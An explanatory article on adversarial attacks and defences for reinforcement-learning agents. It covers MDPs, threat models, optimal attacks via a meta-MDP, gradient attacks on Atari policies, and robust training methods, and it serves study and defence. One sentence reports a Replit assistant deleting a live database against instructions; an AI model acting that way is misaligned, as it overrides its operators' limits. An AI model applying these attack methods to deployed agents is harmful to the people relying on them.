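# Attacks and defences on Markov decision processes, and the reliability of reinforcement learning

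## Markov decision processes and what makes a learned policy reliable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers usually describe its problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty that originated in operations research in the 1950s. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Developers have applied reinforcement learning to driving, health care, finance and robotics, and more recently to training language models.

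An attacker can interfere with any part of this loop. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car in their survey *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker might make the car turn right when it should go straight, insert a false car into its surroundings, or change a reward from +1 to −1 so that the car learns the wrong behaviour. Faults such as a wrong sensor reading can do similar damage without an attacker. How much any of this matters depends on what the agent was supposed to achieve, which the MDP gives a way to quantify.

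### The parts of an MDP

Lei and colleagues write the MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds a distribution over starting states, which matters little for what follows.

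The word "Markov" refers to the assumption about T that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. A modeller can always satisfy this assumption by enlarging the state to include any relevant part of the past.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the discounted sum of that stream is the return:

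G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) gives two reasons for the discount in *Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours policies that reach their goal sooner. Discounting by γ is also equivalent to assuming that the run has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 plans as if the run will last about ten steps on average.

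Returns vary from run to run, since transitions are random. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. Because every return consists of one immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next step, values at neighbouring steps constrain each other:

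V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls equations of this kind, which describe a fixed policy, Bellman expectation equations, and distinguishes them from the Bellman optimality equations, which describe the best achievable policy:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

### A robot that can break

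A two-state MDP illustrates the equations. A robot is either Working or Broken, and the discount factor is 0.9. When it is Working, the robot chooses among three speeds. When it is Broken, its only action is repair, which gives a reward of −5 and returns it to Working at the next step.

| Action when Working | Reward r | Probability of breaking p | Value of always choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 | 10 |
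| Fast | 2 | 0.1 | 14.22 |
| Reckless | 3 | 0.9 | −5.80 |

The last column follows from the Bellman expectation equation. Let W be the value of the Working state and B the value of the Broken state, under a policy that always chooses the same action. Then

W = r + 0.9[(1 − p)W + pB]

B = −5 + 0.9W

Substituting the second line into the first gives W = r − 4.5p + (0.9 − 0.09p)W, and collecting the terms in W gives

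W = (r − 4.5p) / (0.1 + 0.09p)

The numerator is the reward per working step minus the expected discounted cost of any repair that follows it. The denominator would be 0.1 for a robot that never breaks, and it grows with p because the robot earns nothing while it is being repaired.

Always going fast is the best of the three policies, and it satisfies the optimality equation, so no mixture of speeds does better. Under this policy, the action values in the Working state are 13.80 for slow, 14.22 for fast and 10.60 for reckless, so the robot has no reason to deviate even once. A single reckless step followed by fast driving lowers the robot's expected return by 3.62, while driving recklessly at every step lowers it by 20.02.

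### Learning without knowing the model

The calculation above used the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent usually does not know them and has to estimate what it needs from experience. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each step it moves the relevant entry a little way towards what the agent has just experienced:

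Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a small learning rate. The agent does not check the reward r or the next state s′, so a false value for either directly affects the update to the table.

The robot needs a table of four entries. A program that plays a video game from the screen would need entries for every possible image, which is infeasible. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs either action values or the policy itself. The network can generalise to states that did not appear in training, but using it makes learning less predictable. Murphy notes that Q-learning may diverge when an approximation replaces the table. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, provably reach a local optimum for many kinds of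 policy, but their estimates of that direction can be so noisy that learning is slow.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the true state, but in applications it often sees only an observation that reveals part of the state or distorts it. Such a problem is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which many places have the same view of a door but may require different moves. In principle the agent can keep a probability for each state it might be in and update these probabilities after each observation, but computing the best policy this way is intractable in general. Practical systems give the network the last few observations together, or use a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step. The robot's problem would be partially observable if its warning light sometimes stuck, so that Working and Broken looked the same to it.

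### Robustness, stability and reliability

Value measures how well a policy does in the MDP as specified. It does not measure how well the policy does when something differs from the model, or whether a second training run would find the same policy. Researchers use several terms for these qualities, and not always in the same way.

**Robustness** means that stated changes reduce a policy's return by no more than a stated amount. Suppose a policy steers a robot through a maze by camera and finds the exit on every run with clean images. If a little sensor noise makes a door look like a wall, and the robot then circles until its battery is flat, the policy is not robust to that noise. A claim of robustness has to name both the changes and the size of the loss, since no policy is robust to every change. For example, somebody can check the claim that the return falls by at most 5 per cent if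 no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the robustness of agents built on language models by dividing their success rate under perturbation by their success rate without it, with the ratio capped at 1. This measure can mislead because it averages over only the perturbations that the testers tried. An agent can score close to 1 and still fail under a small change that they didn't test.

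**Stability** is the consistency of results across training runs. Researchers usually test it by retraining with a different random seed, the number that initialises the random number generator and so determines such things as the network's initial weights. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model under two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithfulness, with three seeds each, and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. Under the accuracy objective, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. The spread between seeds was larger than the difference between the two objectives, which the experiment was meant to compare.

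Other cases are milder. The policy in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), which assigns doses in early drug trials, selected the correct dose with a probability between about 0.538 and 0.581 depending on the seed, a range wider than the estimated sampling error of the test set. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found little variation when it trained code-writing language models with three seeds in each of three settings. The standard deviation of the pass rate was below 0.5 per cent for models with 32 billion parameters and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 per cent for models with 7 billion, and the ranking of the three settings did not change. These studies measured different quantities, and three to five seeds is a small sample, so they do not support a general figure for how unstable reinforcement learning is. They do show that one run is not enough to measure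 how much a result depends on the seed.

A high score is no guarantee of stability either. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared five algorithms on continuous control tasks and four variants of deep Q-learning on 60 Atari games. They looked at the spread of results and also at the average of the worst ones, since a user who can afford to train only once may get one of those. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the best on these measures. (Their vocabulary differs from the definition above: they call consistency across runs "reproducibility" and keep "stability" for smooth progress within a single run.)

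A stricter standard requires the same policy, not just a similar return. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) adopts a definition under which two runs that share internal randomness but use fresh data from the environment must, with high probability, produce identical policies. The robot example shows why someone might want this. If going fast broke the robot with probability 0.185 instead of 0.1, fast and slow would both be worth about 10. Two training runs could then have equal returns even though one produced a robot that never breaks and the other produced one that breaks after every five or six working steps.

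**Reliability** is acceptable performance in the conditions of actual use. Suppose a factory needs a value of at least 12 from the robot. The designers assumed that the probability of breaking at full speed was 0.1, but on the factory's floor it is 0.12. The formula then gives a value of 13.18, which is above 12, so the factory can call the robot reliable.

Reliability depends on robustness and stability, but neither is sufficient for it. The slow policy is entirely robust to changes in how easily the robot breaks at higher speeds, but with a value of 10 it is no use to this factory. A training algorithm that produced the reckless policy every time would be perfectly stable. The same problem arises with a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for consistency across repeated attempts at a task. An agent that fails every time scores 1, the same as an agent that succeeds every time, while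 an agent that succeeds on half its attempts scores 0.

Their own account of reliability draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can do serious harm. It has four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (a limit on how bad failures get). They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. One of the failures that prompted the work occurred when an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks.

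Lei and colleagues open the closing discussion of their survey by calling the development of stable and reliable algorithms an important direction for reinforcement learning, and continue: "Attacks and defences of MDP in this area are both key elements." They give no argument for this claim and move on to a list of challenges that reinforcement learning shares with other kinds of machine learning. Earlier in the survey, they describe the aim of security research as a model whose performance stays reliable and stable under sudden interference or change, which is closer to robustness than to stability or reliability.

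## What counts as an attack on a Markov decision process

An attack on an MDP is a deliberate change to an agent's states, observations, actions, transitions or rewards. Faults can cause the same changes, but an attacker can look for the most damaging change and when to make it. The danger of an attack and the strength of a defence depend on the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Security researchers call a description of these a threat model.

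### Threat models

A threat model specifies which part of the MDP the attacker changes, and whether the change happens during training or in use. The two are connected because some changes affect an agent only while it is learning. Giving it false rewards during training is a form of poisoning, but a trained policy no longer responds to rewards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves reward changes out of its account of robustness in use.

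Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the internals of the victim's policy, including its network weights, while a black-box attacker sees only the victim's behaviour. Lei and colleagues use "grey-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows how the developers trained the agent but not the resulting weights.

An attacker usually wants to lower the victim's return, but may instead want the victim to follow a particular policy or end up in a particular state, which need not lower the return. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Hussenot and colleagues in which altered observations made a deep Q-network play Space Invaders much better, scoring close to the average of Rainbow, a stronger algorithm.

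A budget limits the size of the changes, their number, or both. For attacks on rewards, Lei and colleagues give a cost that Rakhsha and colleagues used:

cost = ( Σ |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here r̂ is the reward function after the attack, and the sum runs over all state-action pairs. Suppose an attacker changes two of the robot's rewards by 1 each. The cost is 2 if p = 1 and about 1.41 if p = 2. As p grows, the cost approaches 1, because only the largest change counts in the limit. The same budget can therefore allow quite different attacks in two papers that use different values of p.

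Finally, most attackers need to avoid detection. Wu and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the need to keep lowering the return. Researchers usually handle the conflict by limiting the attacker to a fixed set of perturbations, such as all images that look nearly the same as the true one. The set has to be large enough to include realistic attacks, but not too large. Schott and colleagues explain that a policy that has to do equally well under every imaginable change ends up choosing all its actions with equal probability.

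### Changing the state and changing the observation

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four moments at which the agent and the environment exchange information. An attacker can interfere at each of them.

| Moment | What the attacker changes | What depends directly on the change |
|---|---|---|
| The environment enters a state | The true state | The observation, the reward and the next state |
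| The victim receives an observation | What the victim sees | The victim's choice of action |
| The environment receives an action | The action that takes effect | The reward and the next state |
| The victim receives a reward | The reward it is given | The recorded return, and the policy if the victim is still learning |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because both can make a victim see something unexpected. In the previous section's robot example, an attacker who breaks a working robot lowers its expected return from 14.22 to 7.80, whatever the robot observes. An attacker who hides a breakdown from the robot has no effect, because repair is the only action available in that state. Schott and colleagues explain that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, while a change in the environment's dynamics affects everything that follows. The state-adversarial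 MDP (SA-MDP) models attacks that change only the observation.

The effect of a state change also depends on when in the step it happens. Schott and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that decides to change lanes. If the attacker moves the surrounding cars after the decision but before the manoeuvre, the car acts on outdated information about the traffic. If the attacker moves them after the manoeuvre, the car sees their new positions before it decides again.

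In experiments, altering an observation or an action only requires changing a list of numbers before passing it to a function, while altering the true state requires changing the environment or its simulator. This difference may help explain why attacks on observations are among the most studied, a finding reported by Wu and colleagues.

### Why it differs from fooling an image classifier

Much of the research on attacks started with image classifiers. Given an image x and a classifier f, the attacker looks for the image x′ closest to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). Changing the label is enough for the attack to succeed.

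An attacker changes an agent's actions only to affect the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning and Adversarial thinking*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, notes that agents usually recover from a single mistake, so an attacker has to work out when to attack as well as how. The effects may also take several steps to appear, which makes an attack's success harder to measure.

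A small perturbation may lead a policy to choose action a′ instead of a, but the attack is wasted if both actions have the same action value Q. Lei and colleagues make a similar point, but they consider the attack inefficient if both actions have the same reward, which does not guarantee equal action values. If an attacker makes the robot go slow for one step instead of fast, its immediate reward falls by 1 but its expected return falls by only 0.42. If the attacker makes it go reckless for one step, its immediate reward rises by 1 but its expected return falls by 3.62.

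Differences in action value also explain why timing matters. In some states, every action leads to much the same return, so an attack there achieves little. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), an early attempt to exploit this, introduced the strategically timed attack, which alters the agent's observations at only a small share of steps, partly to avoid detection. On five Atari games, it reduced the reward as much as attacking every step did, while attacking only a quarter of the steps. The paper also introduced the enchanting attack, which uses a series of altered observations to lure the agent to a chosen state and succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* later criticised methods of this kind as heuristics without theoretical principles and proposed an alternative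 for continuous control.

The blog post describes a slower attack by Zhao and colleagues. They watched an agent play, trained a model to imitate it, developed attacks on the imitation and then used them on the original. Some of these attacks had a large effect several moves later. Zhao and colleagues also found that random noise often disrupted agents as much as sophisticated attacks did. Without a comparison to random noise, an experiment therefore cannot show that an attack's design caused the disruption.

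### The attacker's own MDP

An attacker who wants to do lasting damage has to plan ahead, just as the victim does. Suppose an attacker can replace the robot's speed at every working step. If the attacker minimises only the immediate reward, it always chooses slow, and the robot's value is 10. Considering later steps leads it to always choose reckless instead, which lowers the value to −5.80.

So the attacker also faces an MDP. Earlier researchers had modelled attacks on observations this way. McMahan and colleagues extend the idea to all four kinds of attack, alone or in combination, and call the result a meta-MDP.

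- **States.** The attacker's state records what has happened so far in the current time step. It is first s, then (s, o), then (s, o, a) and finally (s, o, a, r), where o is the observation.
- **Actions.** At each of the four moments, the attacker chooses a replacement for the newest item from a set of feasible changes. This set can depend on everything in the attacker's current state. To rule out one kind of attack, the modeller allows only the original item at that moment.
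- **Transitions.** The environment generates an observation from the replaced state. The victim's policy then chooses an action from the replaced observation. The replaced action determines the reward and the next state.
- **Rewards.** The attacker receives nothing at the first three moments and g(s, a, r) at the fourth, where r is the reward after any replacement. Setting g = −r gives an attacker who wants to minimise the victim's return. Setting g to 1 when the victim's action matches a target policy, and to 0 otherwise, gives an attacker who wants to control its behaviour.
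- **Discount.** Four moves of the attacker make up one step of the original MDP, so the attacker's discount factor is the fourth root of γ. For the robot, this is about 0.974.

The construction works because the victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker can treat the victim as a part of the environment that responds to inputs with known or learnable probabilities. Any optimal policy in the meta-MDP is an optimal attack, and at least one such policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

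Standard algorithms can solve an MDP in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The remaining question is how large the meta-MDP is. Writing |S| for the number of states, and so on, the number of attacker's states is at most

|S| + |S||O| + |S||O||A| + |S||O||A||R|

The robot has two states, two observations, four actions and four possible rewards, so the attacker's meta-MDP has at most 2 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 86 states. The meta-MDP is therefore polynomially larger than the original, and the attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. This holds only if the number of possible rewards is finite or the attacker does not change the rewards.

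An attacker who does not know the environment or the victim's policy can learn an optimal attack with ordinary reinforcement learning, by practising against a victim whose policy stays fixed. The attacker must see the true state, observation, action and reward at every step.

Two extensions make the attacker's problem larger. If the victim remembers earlier observations, the attacker's state has to include that memory, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A limit of k on the total number of attacks, which matters for strategic timing, requires adding a counter to the state, because the feasible sets depend only on the current step. The counter multiplies the number of states by at most k + 1.

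McMahan and colleagues test the method on a 10 × 10 grid in which the victim has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. The victim earns 1 for each step that ends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3. The attacker can interfere only near the other two corners, which nobody monitors. An optimal attack on observations reduces the victim's total to −100, an attack on the true state to 0, and an attack on actions to −160.

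Moving the victim directly does the least damage because, as McMahan and colleagues explain, the victim leaves the lava immediately after the attacker puts it there, whereas an attacker who controls the victim's actions can force it in repeatedly. The order of the three results depends on the layout and rewards of this grid, so it is not a general ranking.

### Why the best defence is harder to find

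A defence against one particular attack is not enough, because the attacker can switch to another. An attacker might even lie about the planned attack to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker. McMahan and colleagues therefore define an optimal defence as the policy with the highest value when the attacker responds optimally to it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and responds.

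Computing this defence is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from any partially observable problem in which the agent sees o(s) when the true state is s. This problem can be turned into a fully observable MDP with the same states and an attacker whose only permitted move in state s is to show the victim o(s) instead of s. The victim's best defence is then the best policy for the original problem. Finding the best memoryless policy for such problems is NP-hard, even approximately, so finding the best memoryless defence is too.

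The attacker in this proof has no choices. The victim's problem is hard only because the victim cannot see the true state. If a robot's warning light always shows the same colour, the robot faces the same computational problem whether an attacker or a loose wire is responsible.

If the attacker cannot alter observations and the environment is otherwise fully observable, the problem becomes much easier. McMahan and colleagues prove two results for this case, again assuming that there are finitely many rewards or that the attacker does not attack them. If the attacker wants to minimise the victim's return, the victim can compute an optimal memoryless defence in polynomial time and learn one from a polynomial amount of experience. If the run has a fixed length, the victim can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time whatever the attacker wants, although the best action may depend on the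 number of steps left.

The second result uses backward induction. The victim starts with the last step and works out how the attacker would respond to each action in each state. It selects the action that is best given that response, then repeats the calculation for the previous step. Neither side benefits from choosing at random, because the attacker sees the victim's action before responding.

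Suppose an attacker can leave the robot's speed unchanged or raise it by one level, from slow to fast or from fast to reckless. If the robot always chooses fast, the attacker will raise the speed to reckless and reduce the robot's value to −5.80. If the robot always chooses slow, the attacker's best option is to leave the speed unchanged, since going fast would help the robot. Always choosing slow is therefore the optimal defence. It guarantees a value of 10, which is 4.22 less than the robot would get by always going fast if nobody attacked.

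### What the asymmetry means in practice

The results do not show that attackers have a decisive advantage, because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states and observations, which can be enormous. A camera with only 400 black-or-white pixels can produce 2⁴⁰⁰ different images, or about 10¹²⁰. Nobody can solve an MDP of that size exactly, so an attacker of a deep reinforcement learning system has to rely on approximate methods, as its developers do. This only partly reassures the developers, because an approximate search that finds no damaging attack does not prove that none exists.

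NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so particular problems may be easy, and a defence can be useful without being optimal. In the grid, the attacker could not alter anything in the monitored area. McMahan and colleagues computed a defence that takes a path between the two unmonitored regions and earns the full 3 points under the strongest possible attack.

The comparison between attack and defence also depends on what each side can observe. In McMahan and colleagues' model, the attacker sees the whole interaction and can deceive the victim about the state. An attacker with only a partial view would, like the victim, face a partially observable problem, and would no longer be guaranteed an efficient solution.

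A defence that can be computed efficiently may still be a poor one. If an attacker can replace any speed with reckless at every step, all of the robot's policies have a value of −5.80, so the optimal defence is no better than any other. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal defence may be useless against an attacker who is too powerful, and recommend better detection to restrict what attackers can do. Their results also seem to be a reason to protect sensors in particular, because ruling out false observations can make an intractable problem tractable. That benefit is clearest for problems small enough to write down as a table.

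### How surveys classify attacks

Lei and colleagues classify attacks by the component of the MDP that they target: state and action, environment, or reward. Their "environment" includes the transition probabilities and the agent's physical surroundings. Wu and colleagues classify attacks by perturbation type and target, with four main categories: state space, action space, reward function and model space. Attacks on the model space change the structure or parameters of the victim's network, which is not part of the MDP. Schott and colleagues divide attacks on trained agents more simply, into those that alter what the agent observes and those that alter how the environment behaves.

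These categories overlap and can mislead a reader. Both of the broader surveys discuss an attack by Chan and colleagues that perturbs the input features that most affect an agent's cumulative reward. Lei and colleagues list it as an attack on the environment, while Wu and colleagues list it under the state space, as a manipulation of observations. Wu and colleagues also place the work of Rakhsha and colleagues under the state space, although it changes rewards and transition probabilities. Counts of "state attacks" are therefore not comparable between surveys, and a defender cannot tell from the label alone whether the attacker changed the true state or only the victim's view of it.

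## Attacks on what the agent observes

Research on attacks that alter only an agent's observations began with video games, because a game screen is an image and researchers already knew how to fool networks that classify images.

### Small changes to game screens

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked trained agents on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with three algorithms, including deep Q-learning. The policies took the last four screens as input, each reduced to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels with brightness between 0 and 1.

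The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and others had developed for image classifiers. It uses a loss J that is low when the network strongly favours its usual action. The attacker calculates how J would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

The method is effective because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the network's preference for one action over another is a weighted sum of d inputs, with all weights of the same size w. Changing every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by εwd. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift it by only about εw√d. With 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 inputs, the deliberate change has about 168 times the effect. Real networks are not linear, but they are often close enough to linear around a given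 image for the method to work.

In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's average score by half or more. One step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so storing the altered image in that format would erase the change. An attacker limited to changes this small would have to alter the numbers just before they entered the network, and that access is hard to get. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a lot did even more damage for the same total change. In Pong, one of these attacks drew a false ball below the real one.

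Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attacks. They calculated the perturbations using a policy they had trained and applied them to a different policy for the same game. These attacks were weaker, especially when the two policies had been trained with different algorithms, but they still lowered scores substantially in most games.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found that gradient-based changes were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on Pong. Zhao and colleagues' finding that noise often does as well as a designed attack therefore does not hold in general. The 2017 paper also used the agent's value function to choose which frames to alter, which was more efficient than altering every frame.

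### The state-adversarial MDP

These experiments measured the damage done by particular attacks, but not by the worst possible attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the SA-MDP to study the worst case. It consists of an ordinary MDP and a perturbation set B(s) for each state s. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent some ŝ from B(s), and the agent draws its action from π(a | ŝ). The reward and the next state still depend on s.

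In the experiments, B(s) contains every observation whose numbers are all within ε of their true values. This suits sensor readings and pixels but not text, so prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in what a language model reads, needs a different perturbation set.

For a fixed policy π, let W(s) be the value of state s under the worst attacker. It satisfies a version of the Bellman expectation equation:

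W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. The only addition is the minimum over what the agent might see. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from W(s) = 0 everywhere, solves the equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so W converges to the true worst-case values.

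Choosing the policy is harder than evaluating it. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that an SA-MDP may have no memoryless policy that is best from every state, even if the policy can choose actions at random.

For example, suppose the environment picks one of two states, L or R, with equal probability at every step, regardless of what the agent does. The agent chooses left or right and earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the state. The attacker can show the agent either label, whatever the true state. The discount factor is 0.9.

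| Policy | Average value without an attack | Worst-case value in L | Worst-case value in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the label | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Always right | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Flip a coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who always shows the wrong label reduces the first policy's return to zero. The other three policies ignore the label, so the attacker cannot affect them. An agent that always goes left will be correct half the time from the next step onward. Those future rewards are worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 at the next step, or 4.5 when discounted to the present. The agent also earns 1 immediately if the current state is L.

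No other memoryless policy is best in both states either, since that would take a value of 5.5 in each, or 11 in total, and the attacker can hold the total to 10 or less. A policy has one probability of going left when it sees L and another when it sees R, with m the lower of the two and M the higher. In state L the attacker shows the label that gives m, and in state R the label that gives M. The agent is then right with probability m in L and 1 − M in R, so its values in the two states add up to 10(1 − M + m), which is at most 10.

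The example also shows that deterministic policies are not enough. The coin flip guarantees 5 in both states, and no deterministic policy does at least as well in both.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage that an attacker can do. The bound uses the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The worst attack lowers the value of any state by at most α times the largest such distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), where

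α = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × (largest absolute reward)

In the example, α is 182, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker cannot change the action probabilities by more than about 0.055. With γ = 0.99 and the same range of rewards, the threshold falls to about 0.005. The theorem gives a reason to train policies whose actions change little within B(s), but it rarely gives a useful certificate on the return.

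### Penalising changes in the policy

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the agent is attacked while it learns. Early versions worked badly. Zhang and colleagues tested them on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With ordinary training, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, earned an average return of 3,168 when it was not attacked. When they attacked half of the training steps, PPO learned a policy that earned 174 without an attack and 42 under one.

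Their own method adds a penalty to the training objective for changes in the policy within B(s):

expected return − κ Σ max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

The sum is over the states that the agent visits, κ is the weight of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference that is easier to compute than total variation. In continuous control, the policy usually draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed variance σ². When the action is a single number, D is (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))² / (2σ²), so the penalty discourages the mean action from changing near each visited state. The version for Q-networks applies a penalty when any observation in B(s) brings another action's value close to or above that of the usual action.

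The worst ŝ is hard to find. The difference between the two distributions and its gradient are both zero at ŝ = s, so a gradient search that starts at the true state cannot move. Adding random noise gets the search started, but the search may still miss the worst observation. The alternative is to calculate an upper bound on the difference over all of B(s) and train the network to lower that bound.

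The table shows results for agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with upper bounds. For the two robots, the attacked return is the lowest return across five attacks, and for the games it is the return under a ten-step gradient attack.

| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
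| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,401 | 4,690 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the attack made a perfect player lose every point. The penalty removed this effect entirely. The bounds also proved that no attack within the budget could change the agent's action on any frame of the tested Pong and Freeway games. The same was true of 98 per cent of actions in Bank Heist but less than half in Road Runner.

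RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen and others introduced in 2021, also builds its training loss from bounds on the network's outputs, which it computes with interval arithmetic. Suppose that a unit in the network computes 2x − 3y, that x is 1 and y is 0.5, and that an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The unit's output is normally 0.5, but under attack it can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an interval for each of the network's outputs, and training penalises the bad outcomes that these intervals allow.

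Interval arithmetic can overestimate the danger because it ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x can vary by 0.1 in either direction, their difference is always 0, but their intervals allow any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Training on such bounds may make a policy more cautious than real attacks require.

### Training against a learned attacker

A policy can fail under attack even if its network processes every observation sensibly. In the L and R example, the agent that follows the label has no network, and its worst-case return is still 0. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish this weakness from the fragility of the network and propose to address it by training the agent against an attacker that also learns.

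The attacker is a second neural network. It takes the true state as input and outputs a change to it, clipped so that the altered state stays within B(s). It learns with PPO to minimise the return of a fixed victim, without access to the victim's weights.

This attack was stronger than earlier ones. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an ordinary PPO agent earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack. The strongest previous attack reduced this to 268, which roughly means the robot stopped moving. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk in the wrong direction.

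The defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), updates the agent's network while the attacker's stays fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. For each method and task, the 2021 study trained 21 agents, attacked all of them in six ways and reported the agent with the median robustness. The table gives that agent's lowest average return under the six attacks. "Memory" means the policy used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

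| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Learned attacker | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| Learned attacker and memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

The combination of all three was the most robust on every task. When each was used alone, the learned attacker did not beat the penalty. (Zhang and colleagues write that it did on Hopper and Walker2d, but the returns they report show the opposite.) The difference between the two was greatest on Ant, whose observations have 111 numbers, compared with 11 to 17 for the other three robots. They conclude that the network's fragility matters more in such high-dimensional tasks, and the penalty addresses that fragility directly.

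### What memory adds

If the attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, so memory can help. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this in 2021 with a small grid containing a target and several traps. The attacker could show the agent a neighbouring square instead of the one it was in. The best ordinary policy repeatedly walked into a trap, while a policy with eight memory states earned a nearly perfect score against the same attacker.

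However, an attacker who knows about the memory can respond to it. In the experiments with robots, memory helped little when agents had not trained against an attacker. The ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM still fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. When agents with and without memory were both trained against a learned attacker, the one with memory was more robust on all four tasks.

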